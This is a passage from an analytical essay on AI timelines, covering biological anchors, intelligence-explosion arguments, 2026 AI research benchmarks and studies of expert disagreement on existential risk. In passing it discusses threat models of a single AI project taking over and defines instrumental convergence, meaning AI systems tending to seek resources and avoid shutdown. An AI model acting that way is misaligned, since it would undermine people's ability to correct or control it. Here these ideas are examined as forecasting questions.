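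The largest training runs have therefore reached the direct estimate for one human childhood but remain far below the estimate for evolution. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, the computation used to train leading language models has grown fivefold each year since 2020. At that rate, a run of 10⁴¹ operations would come in about 20 years. But training costs have been rising 3.5-fold a year, so the run would cost tens of billions of times as much as today's, and growth can't continue that long on those terms. On a constant budget, with chips improving at their recent rate of 49% a year per dollar, it would take about 80 years. Cotra expected better methods to reduce the evolution anchor to around 10³⁶ operations by 2100, which would shorten the wait on a constant budget to about 50 years.

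The lower anchors are easier to test. Cotra stated them in terms of 2020 methods, and according to the Epoch AI data that Alexander uses, methods have since improved by a factor of about three a year. After six years at that rate, a 10²⁷ training run is equivalent to roughly 7 × 10²⁹ in 2020 terms, well past the lifetime anchor's median. Yet AI has not changed the world on the scale of the industrial revolution. Either that anchor was too low, as Cotra's small weight on it implied, or the AI is good enough and its effects are slow to spread, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect.

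### Yudkowsky's case against the anchors

People who expect AI to take a long time attacked this method, but one of its harshest critics, Eliezer Yudkowsky, expected AI sooner than Cotra did. His 2021 essay *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, subtitled "The Trick That Never Works", opens with an imaginary conversation in 1988 with Moravec, who had projected strong AI for about 2010.

Yudkowsky's main objection was that you can't infer how much computation an engineered design will need from how much a brain or evolution used, because engineers work by different methods. Since those methods keep changing, he expected new ones to make the calculation irrelevant before anyone could afford the amounts of computation in it. He considered "AGI eventually" a safe prediction, because human brains show that the problem can be solved and people keep making progress on it. But he thought the timing could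 almost never be predicted more than about two years ahead. People had foreseen nuclear weapons, for instance, but not that they would arrive in 1945.

Separately, he also thought the method's dates were too late, whatever its merits. If the current approach would succeed only in the 2050s, he reasoned, researchers would probably find a better one before then.

Karnofsky replied that critics had mistaken a bound for a forecast. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he agreed with most of the specific weaknesses they had raised but still found the method useful. He also thought Yudkowsky had misread the report as assuming that transformative AI would come from present-day machine learning. The anchors describe a method that is crude and expensive but ought to work. If people find a better one, AI will arrive earlier, which doesn't contradict a claim about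 how late it could arrive. On his blog, Cold Takes, he called Cotra's work, with caveats, the forecast he found most informative on the subject.

This defends the anchors well against Yudkowsky but less well against sceptics, because an upper bound has to hold even in unfavourable cases. The evolution anchor could be too low if evolution needed a million planets to produce intelligence, or if the simulated world had to be so realistic that it took far more computing power to run. Cotra sets aside 10% of her probability for possibilities of this kind. A sceptic who thinks that people lack some essential idea, and not just computing power, can fairly ask her to set aside more.

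Five years later, Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reviewed the dispute. Alexander concludes that the method mostly worked but that its forecast was still about twenty years too late. Progress since 2020 has come largely from more computation, as Cotra assumed, and no new approach of the kind Yudkowsky described has taken over. But Cotra's estimates, and those in a 2023 model by Davidson that built on her work, had effective computation for AI growing 3.6-fold a year, when it actually grew 10.7-fold. The largest error was in the rate at which methods improve, which she put at 30% a year when it was closer to 200%. She had based that figure mainly on one study of image recognition and had said it was the part she had researched least. When the analyst John Crox put the newer numbers into Davidson's model, it gave a date of 2030 for AGI.

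So Yudkowsky was right that the forecast was too late, although not for the reason he thought most likely. The biology turned out to matter less than either side of that argument supposed. Alexander reports that dropping every anchor except a human brain working on tasks of hours to days barely changes Cotra's dates, because the high and low anchors roughly cancel out. (He gives 10⁴⁵ for the evolution anchor, well above Cotra's median, but for the same reason this hardly affects his conclusion.)

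### Which doubts the argument answers

Human brains exist, however unlikely their evolution was, so if they work by ordinary physical processes, a physical system can be as intelligent as a person. The selection effect weakens only the inference that human-level intelligence is easy to reach.

Chalmers argues for the same conclusion without appealing to evolution. He reasons that the brain is a machine, that people will eventually be able to simulate it closely, and that a close enough simulation would behave as people do. Some philosophers deny that the brain follows rules or runs an algorithm, but Chalmers answers that engineers could then build systems that exploit whatever the brain does instead. To reject the argument, an opponent has to say that something non-physical affects how people behave and that nobody could reproduce it. Chalmers finds little evidence for that view but doesn't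 consider the question entirely settled.

The evolution of human intelligence therefore seriously weakens only the sceptical prior that machine intelligence is impossible. Fisher and Severini's reading of Searle and McGinn falls into this category, as does some of what Bentley said to Kruel. But giving up that belief may change a forecast very little. If someone assigns probability q to AGI being impossible and then abandons that belief completely, their probability of AGI by any given date rises by a factor of 1 ÷ (1 − q). For a person who was 20% sure it was impossible, a 4% chance of AGI by 2036 becomes 5%. If Tom was 50% sure, his 0.1% chance of catastrophe becomes 0.2%, which is still far from Ruth's estimate. Only someone who was nearly certain that AGI was impossible would see a large change. For a person who was 99% sure, the probabilities rise a hundredfold.

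Chalmers's argument does little to undermine the belief that AGI is far off, and it is fully consistent with Littman's forecast of smart machines in the distant future. In 2010, Chalmers himself thought human-level AI within three decades would be surprising, though he gave it a better than even chance before 2100. He thought the obstacle was finding the right algorithms, and evolution's success doesn't show how long people will take to find them, let alone whether machines could then go faster or further than evolution did.

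The cost estimates make the longest forecasts somewhat harder to defend. Someone who expects AGI to take several centuries has to think that computing will stop getting cheaper, that methods will stop improving, or that intelligence needs much more computation than Cotra's evolution anchor estimates. Each of these is possible, but a sceptic who expects AGI in 2080 doesn't have to believe any of them.

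## Whether machines could outpace biological evolution

People who accept that machines can be intelligent often go on to say that machines will outpace evolution. That phrase covers three different claims:

- Engineers can find capable designs much faster than natural selection can.
- Those designs can go well past human ability.
- Machines that design machines can speed up their own improvement. Taken far enough, this is an intelligence explosion, meaning rapid growth in capability that occurs when AI systems improve AI systems.

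Hardly anyone disputes that engineers work faster than natural selection when designing vehicles or bridges. The sharpest disagreement is about whether machines could speed up their own improvement, and people often argue that they could using evidence that supports only other claims. Littman expected human-level machines one day but gave only a 1% chance that such a machine would become vastly more intelligent within five years.

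### Six premises under an interview

In the discussion under Kruel's interview with Littman, a sceptic complained that the case for an intelligence explosion makes it sound as if many routes lead there, when really a long list of assumptions must all hold. Another reader, who thought machines would become better inventors than people, replied by listing the assumptions and giving a confidence level for each.

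| Premise | Confidence |
|---|---|
| 1. In the last hundred years people have built systems meant to achieve goals, called "technology" for short | Almost 1 |
| 2. Some technology is much better at its goal than the closest thing evolution produced, as machines are at moving freight | Almost 1 |
| 3. Evolution would have needed millennia to match that technology | Over 0.99 |
| 4. Human intelligence is mainly responsible for that technology | About 0.9 |
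| 5. Technology that does the inventing part of what human intelligence does is possible in principle | Over 0.99 |
| 6. Such technology, once built, would be much better than human intelligence at developing technology | Over 0.95 |

The product of the last four probabilities is 0.99 × 0.9 × 0.99 × 0.95, or about 0.84. The proponent concluded, with a little over 80% confidence, that people could in principle build machines much better than themselves at developing technology.

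Only premise 3 is about evolution's speed, and the conclusion doesn't need it. Without it, the product is 0.85. The conclusion also gives no date and doesn't mention machines improving themselves, so the list supports only the claim that designs can exceed human ability. Support for that claim depends mostly on premise 6, which nearly restates the conclusion. Someone who already doubts that machines could beat people at invention won't give premise 6 a probability of 0.95. At 0.3, the product drops to 0.26 if the other probabilities stay the same.

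The proponent took the sceptic's reply as a rejection of premise 5 or 6 and was delighted that they had at least found where they differed. The sceptic objected to putting any numbers on informal arguments but, if forced, would have put the probability at about 1% that somebody would soon find a simple program that improves itself until it takes over.

### Rockets, signposts and workshops

The sceptic first objected to premise 2. Rockets are faster than any animal, but natural selection never favoured animals that could reach orbit. A fair comparison would use an ability that both engineering and natural selection have favoured, such as carrying a given weight through the air on little energy. The sceptic thought bat sonar, photosynthesis and human walking showed how good evolution's designs can be.

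The proponent expected machines to outperform living things in those areas too, and they partly have in capturing sunlight. An ordinary solar panel turns about a fifth of the sunlight that hits it into electricity, while most crops store only 1% or 2% as plant matter. But a plant also builds and repairs itself from air, water and soil, which a solar panel can't do, so which is better depends on whether you count those abilities as well as efficiency.

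The objection is weaker still for intellectual tasks. Natural selection never favoured skill at proving theorems or designing computer programs, so by the sceptic's own reasoning these tasks resemble the rocket's race, and there is no reason to expect people to be close to the limit. Another reader made a related point about physics and engineering. Our ancestors would have built a technological civilisation as soon as they were clever enough, so people are probably about as bad at these subjects as a species can be and still build one. That is a decent reason to think greater ability is possible, but it doesn't show how much greater or how hard it would be to reach.

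The sceptic also argued that more thinking power helps with a well-defined problem, but that nothing shows where conceptual revolutions lie among all the possible ideas. A chimpanzee's brain sped up a million times probably wouldn't reach human-level intelligence. The sceptic doubted that a Babylonian mathematician sped up a million times would invent place-value notation in a few days, let alone quantum physics. The Babylonians in fact already had place-value notation, in base 60. At that speed each day holds about 2,700 years of thought, but one mind probably couldn't get from Babylonian mathematics to quantum physics without instruments or anyone to talk to.

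Evolution only partly supports this objection, however. The sceptic called it great at finding needles in haystacks, but it took billions of years and could only pass through designs that each worked well enough to survive. Engineers can keep working on an idea that is useless until the last part is in place. This gives engineered search a real advantage, even if it doesn't show engineers where to look.

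A third reader was uneasy about premise 4, arguing that technology comes from a great deal of tinkering. If everyone could think twice as fast, this reader said, inventions would not arrive twice as fast, because progress is limited by how fast people can build and test things. The proponent conceded that reaching the same conclusions sooner has almost nothing to do with technological development, and offered to rewrite premises 4 to 6 without the word "intelligence".

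A formula that engineers use for computers makes this objection exact. If thinking takes up a share s of a project's time and becomes k times faster, then

speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − s + s/k)

If a third of a project's time goes on thinking, doubling the speed of thinking makes the whole project 1.2 times as fast, and even instant thinking makes it only 1.5 times as fast. This calculation assumes that a better thinker builds and tests the same things. If a better thinker needs fewer tests, the time spent on building and testing shrinks as well. Researchers can now measure whether machines can choose their tests better than people.

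### Kelly's case against the ladder

Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of Wired magazine, makes the workshop objection in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, an essay on his blog The Technium. He criticises what he calls "thinkism", the belief that only a shortage of intelligence holds progress back. He argues that nobody can work out how a cell ages just by reading the existing literature and thinking about it. Experiments on living things take days, months or years because a cell's metabolism can't be hurried, and physicists a thousand times cleverer than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. Simulations help pick out promising paths, but they run faster than the things they represent only by leaving something out, and people still have to check them against reality.

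Kelly's larger argument is that "smarter than humans" has no clear meaning. Evolution has no ladder of intelligence like the one people picture, with animals below us and AI climbing past, since a cockroach's lineage has survived as long as ours. Intelligence consists of many abilities that vary separately. Squirrels, for example, remember where they buried thousands of acorns, which no person could do. Because human minds are one specialised type among many and engineers always face trade-offs, Kelly expects hundreds of kinds of AI, each better than people at some things and none better at everything. He also sees no reason to assume that abilities can grow without limit, and asks what evidence there is that people are not already at the maximum.

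Kelly argues that intelligence can't be ranked on a single ladder, and he illustrates this with muscle. Two hundred years after the industrial revolution, machines as a class beat people at every physical feat, yet no single machine does everything an average person can. This comparison hurts his case as much as it helps, because the industrial revolution, which is the benchmark for transformative AI, changed the world without an all-purpose machine. A collection of specialised AI systems that outdid people at research, programming and management would meet that benchmark, whether or not anyone could rank them by intelligence. Kelly's argument does make it harder to say that one AI system is twice as intelligent as another, and many arguments for an intelligence explosion rely on such claims.

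Kelly also asked Ray Kurzweil for evidence that AI was improving exponentially. Kurzweil replied that AI gains one level at a time, and that each level takes exponentially more computation and complexity. Kelly concluded that the effort was growing exponentially while the results rose in steps. He acknowledged that he could be wrong and supported work on making AI safe, much as he supported watching for asteroids.

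### What evolution's history implies about speed

In 2008 Hanson and Yudkowsky spent weeks arguing about intelligence explosions on the blog Overcoming Bias. Both used the long history of life and humanity as evidence but drew different lessons from it.

In Yudkowsky's account, for billions of years natural selection searched blindly and slowly for better designs, and then brains searched much faster. Human brains are only three or four times the size of a chimpanzee's, yet people went from stone tools to the moon in a tiny fraction of the time evolution had taken to produce them. But people could not redesign their own brains. An AI able to rewrite its own program would improve the thing that does the improving, which had never happened before. He thought such a system was likely to become far more capable than everything else, over weeks or hours rather than years or decades.

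Hanson estimated that the human economy doubled about every 225,000 years when people lived by foraging, every 900 years once they farmed, and every 15 years or so after the industrial revolution. Growth became about 250 times faster at the first transition and 60 times faster at the second. Another jump of similar size would cut the doubling time to between three weeks and three months. But in the past two jumps, no single tribe or factory got far ahead of everyone else, because innovations leaked out and people traded.

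Hanson asked his readers to imagine a venture capitalist reading a business plan from a company called UberTool, whose tools help to improve one another. The company plans to spend millions improving them in secret, and to emerge only when its costs are so low that it can "take over the world". An investor would laugh, since real toolmakers depend on thousands of others. Hanson also considered Douglas Engelbart, who in the 1960s set out to build computer tools that would help his team build better ones. Engelbart's group produced the mouse and much else, but its tools did not lead to runaway improvement.

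Hanson and Yudkowsky therefore disagreed less than it seemed. An economy that doubles every few weeks would be as transformative as anything Yudkowsky feared, and Hanson doubted only that one project would get there alone. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who has argued against Yudkowsky for a more gradual rise, is also closer to him than he sounds. The blog post *Continuing the takeoffs debate* points out that the rise Christiano expects is still much faster than any mainstream view predicts.

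Christiano has the best reply to the comparison with chimpanzees. Evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for making technology, doing science or passing on knowledge, because those abilities made little difference to their lives. The huge gap between humans and chimpanzees may therefore show what happens when selection starts to favour such abilities, rather than what happens when a brain gets a little bigger. AI companies have been selecting for useful abilities all along, so on this argument they have no neglected ability that could suddenly improve. Still, evolution's example suggests that neglected abilities can improve very quickly once something selects for them, and companies surely neglect a few.

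In *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, the AI researcher Quintin Pope offers a different explanation of the human leap. Each human brain starts learning almost from scratch, and for most of history nearly everything it learned died with it. Then people began to pass knowledge on. Pope calculates that even if only one part in 10,000 of what each generation learns survives, culture advances about 100,000 times faster than biological evolution. AI developers already keep what a system learns from one small step to the next, so AI has no such leap ahead of it. If Pope is right, human history is strong evidence that engineered search beats natural selection but only weak evidence that AI will suddenly accelerate.

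A toy model shows what Hanson and Yudkowsky would have needed to measure. Let S be how good AI is at AI research. Research effort grows with S, but each further percentage gain gets harder as S rises, and experiments may limit how far extra thinking helps. Then

growth rate of S is proportional to S^(a − b)

where a is how strongly better thinking raises research output, and b is how quickly the remaining improvements get harder. If a is 1 and b is 0.7, every tenfold rise in S doubles the growth rate, and progress runs away. If experiments hold a down to 0.5, every tenfold rise cuts the growth rate by more than a third, and progress slows even though machines do all the thinking. Evolution's history doesn't reveal either number.

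### A counterexample that brute force would probably have missed

In July 2026, the Jacobian conjecture became a difficult test of the claim that no signs point the way to discoveries. The conjecture, which dates from 1939, concerns maps that take a point, given by several numbers, and compute another point using only addition and multiplication. It held that if the output and the input's approximate location are always enough to determine the exact input, then the output alone is enough.

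According to Monash Lens' *'hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx'*, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced on X that the Jacobian conjecture is false in three dimensions. The map he posted sends three different points, (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2), to the same point, (−1/4, 0, 0), so nobody could tell from the output alone which of the three it came from. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) confirmed the result with proof-checking software in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*. They record that the announcement credited the mathematician Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and the AI system Claude Fable with work that led to the map.

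In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), a post on his blog What's new, the mathematician Terence Tao explains why the map was so hard to find. The map consists of three polynomials in three variables, each of up to the seventh degree. Each polynomial has 120 coefficients to adjust, which gives 360 in total, but about 1,300 coefficients in a related polynomial must all be zero for the map to be a counterexample. Tao judged it highly unlikely that anyone would find such a map by brute force.

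Mathematicians later explained the map as a disguised form of multiplying a linear expression by a quadratic one to get a cubic. A typical cubic splits into three linear factors, any of which could have been the linear expression, so three inputs give the same output. Someone who already knows roughly which factor it was can recover the rest. Surprisingly, a slice of this construction can be rewritten as ordinary three-dimensional space, and Tao still has no completely satisfying geometric explanation for that.

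The counterexample is good evidence that machines can go beyond what people have managed, at least in mathematics, since generations of specialists had tried the problem. It is also evidence about search, because a map that satisfies only 1,000 of the 1,300 equations is not a counterexample. A process like natural selection, which needs each step to bring a benefit, would therefore have had little to build on. But a person chose the question, and anyone can check the answer with a page of algebra. Most sciences have no such check. The counterexample also did not improve the system that found it, so it leaves open whether AI can speed up its own progress.

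### Choosing experiments

AI research is a better test of whether machines could outpace evolution, because the systems work on the process that produces them. In *TasteVal* (October 2026), Jaffe and Sherburn gave Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model, eight open-ended AI research tasks. The model designed experiments and drew conclusions, while a separate coding agent, the same throughout, ran the experiments. They also recruited 24 experts and compared the model with the best human attempt on each task. Opus 5.5 used the experiments' computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempts, and this efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

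The result bears directly on the reader who thought testing sets the pace. Take again the project that spends a third of its time thinking and two-thirds on experiments. If thinking became instant it could go at most 1.5 times as fast. If it also needed 2.3 times less experimenting, the limit would rise to about 3.45. The limit keeps rising as the choice of experiments improves, although nobody can choose so well that no experiment is necessary. (Saving computing power is also not quite the same as saving time.)

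Anthropic's similarly named benchmark, TASTE, seems to point the other way. It contains 92 pairs of research proposals on AI safety, and the task is to pick the one that experienced researchers preferred. Human researchers agreed with the answers about 77% of the time, and models did worse. According to a reply in the discussion of *TASTE*, however, the researchers reached better-than-chance agreement only after talking over their judgements, which the models had no chance to do. The benchmark also treats human opinion as the right answer, so a model with better judgement than the researchers would lose points for it. TasteVal scores what the experiments achieved, which is a stronger design for this question.

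Earlier in 2026 the results were less favourable to AI. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, used a public contest in which volunteers try to train a small language model as fast as possible. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that the record fell from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to under two, through 82 improvements. They average about 4% each and together make training 33 times as fast. None was a conceptual revolution, so the contest is a fair example of how much incremental improvements can add up to.

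METR estimated that people needed about 16 hours of work, or $2,500, for each 1% gain, with most of it spent on ideas that failed. It then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve on a record from March 2026. The best two made real gains of about 1% and 1.5%, and the others did worse. METR also calculated the budget below which the AI is the better buy, which ranged from $0 to $3,300 depending on the model. The contest's maintainer judged about 70% of the AI's ideas to be usable in principle, though many were not very original. Those models are now out of date, and Opus 5.5's results in TasteVal suggest that newer ones would do better. Unlike TasteVal, however, METR's test starts from a point where many people have already taken the easy gains, which is where the toy model's b, the rate at which improvements get harder, begins to matter.

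A gain in one part of the work also produces a smaller gain in the whole. Anthropic reported that its staff now merge eight times as much code a day as they did before AI. In METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa argues that, under standard economic assumptions, this means coding agents alone have made individual researchers more than twice as productive, which is a large gain but much less than eightfold.

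### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

If AI is already speeding up AI research, the effect should eventually show in the quality of new models. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published a relevant record of pretraining losses in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Pretraining is the stage at which a model learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, from a huge collection of text. The loss, which Pachocki also calls log-perplexity, measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. It is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. The last column below converts the loss back into a typical probability.

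| Model | Loss | Probability given to the right token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| The model that began solving long-standing mathematics problems | 0.76 | 47% |
| Range in which Pachocki expects further new abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% |

METR calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (November 2026) that pretraining loss had fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as it had from 2022 to 2025. Standard scaling laws, which relate loss to the size of the model and its training, would suggest a slowdown.

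The sevenfold rise comes partly from a slow starting period. The blogger thezvi notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's pretraining barely improved in the nearly three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. OpenAI's progress in those years came almost entirely from work after pretraining, above all from training models to reason step by step. Loss fell slowly while the models improved by other means, so the sevenfold rise overstates how much faster the models as a whole got better. The philosopher Toby Ord has also worried that the curve's shape is a measurement artefact, and OpenAI admits that it tests on a fairly small amount of data. thezvi doubts that an artefact explains the shape.

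The cause of the 2026 acceleration matters more for the claim about self-improvement. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, OpenAI attributes the acceleration mainly to long-term research and investment in computing, and only partly to automation, though AI did contribute to the design of its latest models. So the record is strong evidence against the view that AI progress is running out, but only modest evidence that AI is driving its own progress. Pachocki thinks this could change as soon as 2027. He argues that simple ideas in deep learning have gone unnoticed for years, and that AI may find many of them in quick succession, as it did in mathematics. One weakness of this comparison is that anyone can check a mathematical counterexample in minutes, while checking an idea about pretraining requires training a model.

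The record also bears on Kelly's complaint that nobody has a metric for intelligence. Pachocki claims that one number, the loss, has tracked the appearance of fluent conversation, then reasoning, then research mathematics, but that nobody could have known beforehand which abilities would appear at which value. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, a forum post, compares prediction loss to reaction time in people, which correlates with intelligence, though equal changes in one don't match equal changes in the other. The loss also has an unknown floor, because some text is unpredictable however good the model is. Mint's *Explained* reports that Pachocki expects apparent progress to slow near that floor, while smaller reductions in loss bring larger gains in ability. If so, AI could keep improving while the loss curve flattens, and the size of a drop in loss can't show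 how much AI has improved.

### Erdil's forecast, and what thinking can't hurry

Ege Erdil once expected to wait 30 years or more for AI to drive substantial economic growth, but he has moved much closer to those who expect it sooner. In a debate that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published on November 27, 2026, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation was 2040. Although Erdil is on the side that expects a longer wait, most sceptics would find a 20% prior for the next two years or so alarming.

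Erdil's median of 2040 is consistent with the Jacobian counterexample, TasteVal and OpenAI's curve, because none of them measured how long it takes to automate everything. In METR's *Notes*, Kwa describes a simple model in which AI does 99% of AI research and development by around 2032. The two dates are for different things, and they could both be right if the years between are spent on factories, robots and manual work.

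Even AI research has a speed limit that better thinking may not remove. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Ord models how long each generation of AI takes to help build the next. If each round takes half as long as the one before (12 months, then 6, then 3, and so on), infinitely many rounds fit into 24 months, and the growth curve goes vertical. If a round can never take less than a month, for example because training a model takes that long, the curve never goes vertical. Ord shows that vertical growth requires the time per round to shrink rapidly towards zero, which is harder to achieve than recent economic models suggest.

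Growth can be enormous without reaching infinity on any date. An AI whose capability squares every month goes from 2 to 4, 16, 256 and 65,536 in four months, which is faster than exponential growth. Ord thinks people have neglected this middle case. The difference between it and growth that does reach infinity may not matter much to anyone deciding how worried to be.

Outside AI research, Kelly's point about calendar time still holds almost entirely. All the 2026 results came from work done entirely on computers, without growing cells or building reactors. If a new drug takes ten years to develop, nine of them in patient trials, instant thinking would save one year and make the whole process about 1.1 times as fast.

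Calendar time limits how quickly each experiment finishes, not how much people learn from it. Roughly nine in ten drugs that enter clinical trials fail. If AI chose candidates so well that half succeeded, the same number of trials would yield five times as many drugs without any trial running faster. Anyone who thinks physical experiments rule out rapid change therefore has to believe that AI will be much worse at choosing drugs than Opus 5.5 was at choosing machine learning experiments. That may be true, since biology is messier and its data are thinner. It is harder to argue that medicine will move as fast as mathematics did in 2026, because a trial takes years even if the drug works.

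## Studies of why sceptics and worried experts disagree

Ruth and Tom are imaginary, but their estimates of 20% and 0.1% are close to those of two real groups in 2023. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, had 11 sceptics and 11 concerned experts spend eight weeks trying to find out why they disagreed about the risk of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100. At the end, the median sceptic put the probability at 0.12% and the median concerned expert put it at 20%. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports the results, and a version appeared in the journal Risk Analysis in 2025.

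Other researchers have since surveyed AI specialists, analysed podcast interviews by computer, and polled an audience before and after a public event. None of them set out to measure how much of the disagreement comes from priors, but their results narrow down the other possible causes.

### The 2023 adversarial collaboration

In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree design and carry out a study together. This one grew out of a 2022 tournament in which AI experts and superforecasters (generalists with a record of accurate forecasts) debated extinction risks for months and barely changed each other's minds. Some readers of the results suspected that the superforecasters had never absorbed the case for worry, and others that the experts had spent too long among people who agreed with them. The collaboration was meant to test both suspicions with a smaller group and more time.

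Rosenberg and colleagues picked the sceptics from people who, during the tournament, had given AI less than a 1% chance of causing extinction by 2100 and had explained their forecasts well. Nine were superforecasters and two were specialists. For the worried group, they wanted people likely to put the chance above 10%. They started with people recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, then searched more widely for AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject.

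The gap of about 20 points is partly a result of how participants were recruited. The organisers sought people whose views were far apart, so the gap between the medians doesn't show how far AI researchers in general are from forecasters in general. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funds work on AI risk, helped choose who would represent the worried side. That probably produced able advocates, but their views may have been less varied than those of concerned experts as a whole.

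An existential catastrophe meant either human extinction or a collapse that kept the world's population below one million, or its yearly output below $1 trillion, for at least a million years. The sceptics prepared by reading Karnofsky's essays on the most important century and questioning AI risk specialists in three one-hour sessions. Everyone then argued on a private forum and, every two weeks, had a video call with someone from the other group in which each had to summarise the other's view. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the study, and the median concerned expert spent 31.

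The organisers gave the concerned experts no comparable course in scepticism, so the project was a better test of whether the case for worry persuades sceptics than of whether the case for scepticism persuades concerned experts.

| Chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Sceptics | Concerned experts |
|---|---|---|
| Median at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Median at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
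| Range at the start | 0.0000001% to 3% | 4% to 65% |
| Range at the end | 0.0001% to 2% | 2.4% to 55% |

The lowest starting figure was a typing error. The ratio between the two groups' median odds fell from about 333 to 208. Most of that movement came from the concerned side, where six people lowered their forecasts and nobody raised one. Three of the six said that governments and the public had started taking AI risk more seriously than they expected, just after GPT-4 came out, which had little to do with the sceptics. Another did so after finding that the record of *Homo sapiens* driving other human species to extinction was less bleak than they had thought.

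One sceptic raised their forecast a hundredfold, to one in a million, for a reason that required no new facts about AI. Asked on a call how likely they were to change their mind in the next seven years, the sceptic said perhaps 50%, and that any change would almost certainly be upwards. They then realised that their forecast must already be too low, because a person's current probability has to equal the average of the probabilities they might hold later, weighted by how likely each one is.

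### Whether sceptics have simply not heard the arguments

After the project, Rosenberg and colleagues asked every participant for the three best arguments on each side. The two groups' lists mostly matched. Both groups reported that sceptics think many things would all have to go wrong, that killing everyone is hard, that the case for worry is mainly theoretical, and that people would react to danger in time. Both also reported that concerned experts point to rapid progress, the difficulty of controlling AI, and commercial pressure to cut corners. The organisers took this as moderate evidence that the disagreement did not come from misunderstanding.

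A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's online summary noticed that the sceptics' list of the concerned experts' arguments left out the first one on the experts' own list, that *survival* would require many things to go right. At least one sceptic had heard this argument on a call. It is the mirror image of the sceptics' favourite argument, so the sceptics seem to have understood the worried side's individual points better than how those points fit together.

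Ignorance may still matter more among AI researchers who have never spent 80 hours on the subject. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with graduate training or work experience in machine learning. Most were academics. Field asked how well they knew several ideas from AI safety research, including instrumental convergence, the prediction that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown. About 63% had never heard of it or knew only the name. (In the abstract Field writes that only 21% had heard of it, but 21% is the share who knew it well or fairly well.)

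People who knew the safety literature worried more. Of those familiar with scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% agreed that people can always just turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest. Field found that respondents' beliefs fell into two clusters, in which AI was either a controllable tool or an uncontrollable agent, and suggested that some scepticism comes more from unfamiliarity than from real disagreement.

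The evidence that unfamiliarity with safety concepts explains the disagreement is fairly thin. In Field's survey, the correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and disagreeing that catastrophic risks are overstated was 0.23, so one accounts for about 5% of the variation in the other. It is also unclear which causes which, because people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it. Field emailed 1,090 people and about a tenth replied. The sample included few safety researchers, and most of them came through the fellowship programme that funded the survey.

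Field also ran a small experiment in which respondents read a short passage and then rated the same statements again. Some read a warning by the AI researcher Stuart Russell or the computer scientist Bill Joy, some a dramatic near-future scenario by the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner, and some a Wired article that did not mention extinction. The results were too weak to show that any passage had an effect, and the dramatic scenario did not change ratings more clearly than the Wired article did. A few minutes' reading is a weak test, but the 2023 sceptics had much longer and their median barely moved either.

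Newcomers to the subject are easier to persuade than experts. In March 2026 a Harvard audience attended a talk, a two-sided conversation and a Q&A about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), 89 people answered the same questions before and after. Their median estimate of the probability of extinction or severe disempowerment if AI development continued unimpeded rose from 50% to 70%. Among those who knew little about the subject, 60% raised their estimate and nobody lowered it. None of the self-described experts raised their estimate, and 20% lowered it.

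Bayes' rule would lead us to expect this. One evening is a much larger share of what a newcomer has heard about AI risk than of what an expert has heard, and the expert may have taken the same arguments into account years ago. But the audience had chosen to come, and we can't tell from answers given at an event whether the change lasts.

Going from 50% to 70% feels like a large change, and it multiplies the odds by 2.3. The same multiplication would take the median sceptic of 2023 only from 0.12% to 0.28%, so hardly anyone would notice if a sceptic found the evening as persuasive as the median audience member did.

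### Whether events before 2030 would settle it

The two groups may have disagreed because they expected different things to happen in the next few years. If so, they should be able to name events that would bring their views closer together. Participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would change someone's mind or narrow the gap. Rosenberg and colleagues collected ten-minute forecasts on the most promising cruxes and more careful forecasts, taking about an hour each, on four.

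To rank the questions they needed a measure of how much an answer would change somebody's view. Write U for an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 and C for the event in the crux question. Their measure starts with the distance between two probabilities, a and b, using logarithms to base 10:

KL(a, b) = a × log(a ÷ b) + (1 − a) × log((1 − a) ÷ (1 − b))

This is how much a forecaster who believes b should expect to gain, on a standard accuracy score, by switching to a if a is right. The value of information is the average distance a person expects to move once the question has an answer:

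value of information = P(C) × KL(P(U if C), P(U)) + P(not C) × KL(P(U if not C), P(U))

The value of discrimination applies to two people and measures how much closer an answer should bring them. Their disagreement, D, is KL(a, b) + KL(b, a), where a and b are now their probabilities of U. That works out as the gap between their probabilities multiplied by the gap between the logarithms of their odds, so it combines the two ways of measuring Ruth and Tom's disagreement. Then

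value of discrimination = D now − (p × D if C + (1 − p) × D if not C)

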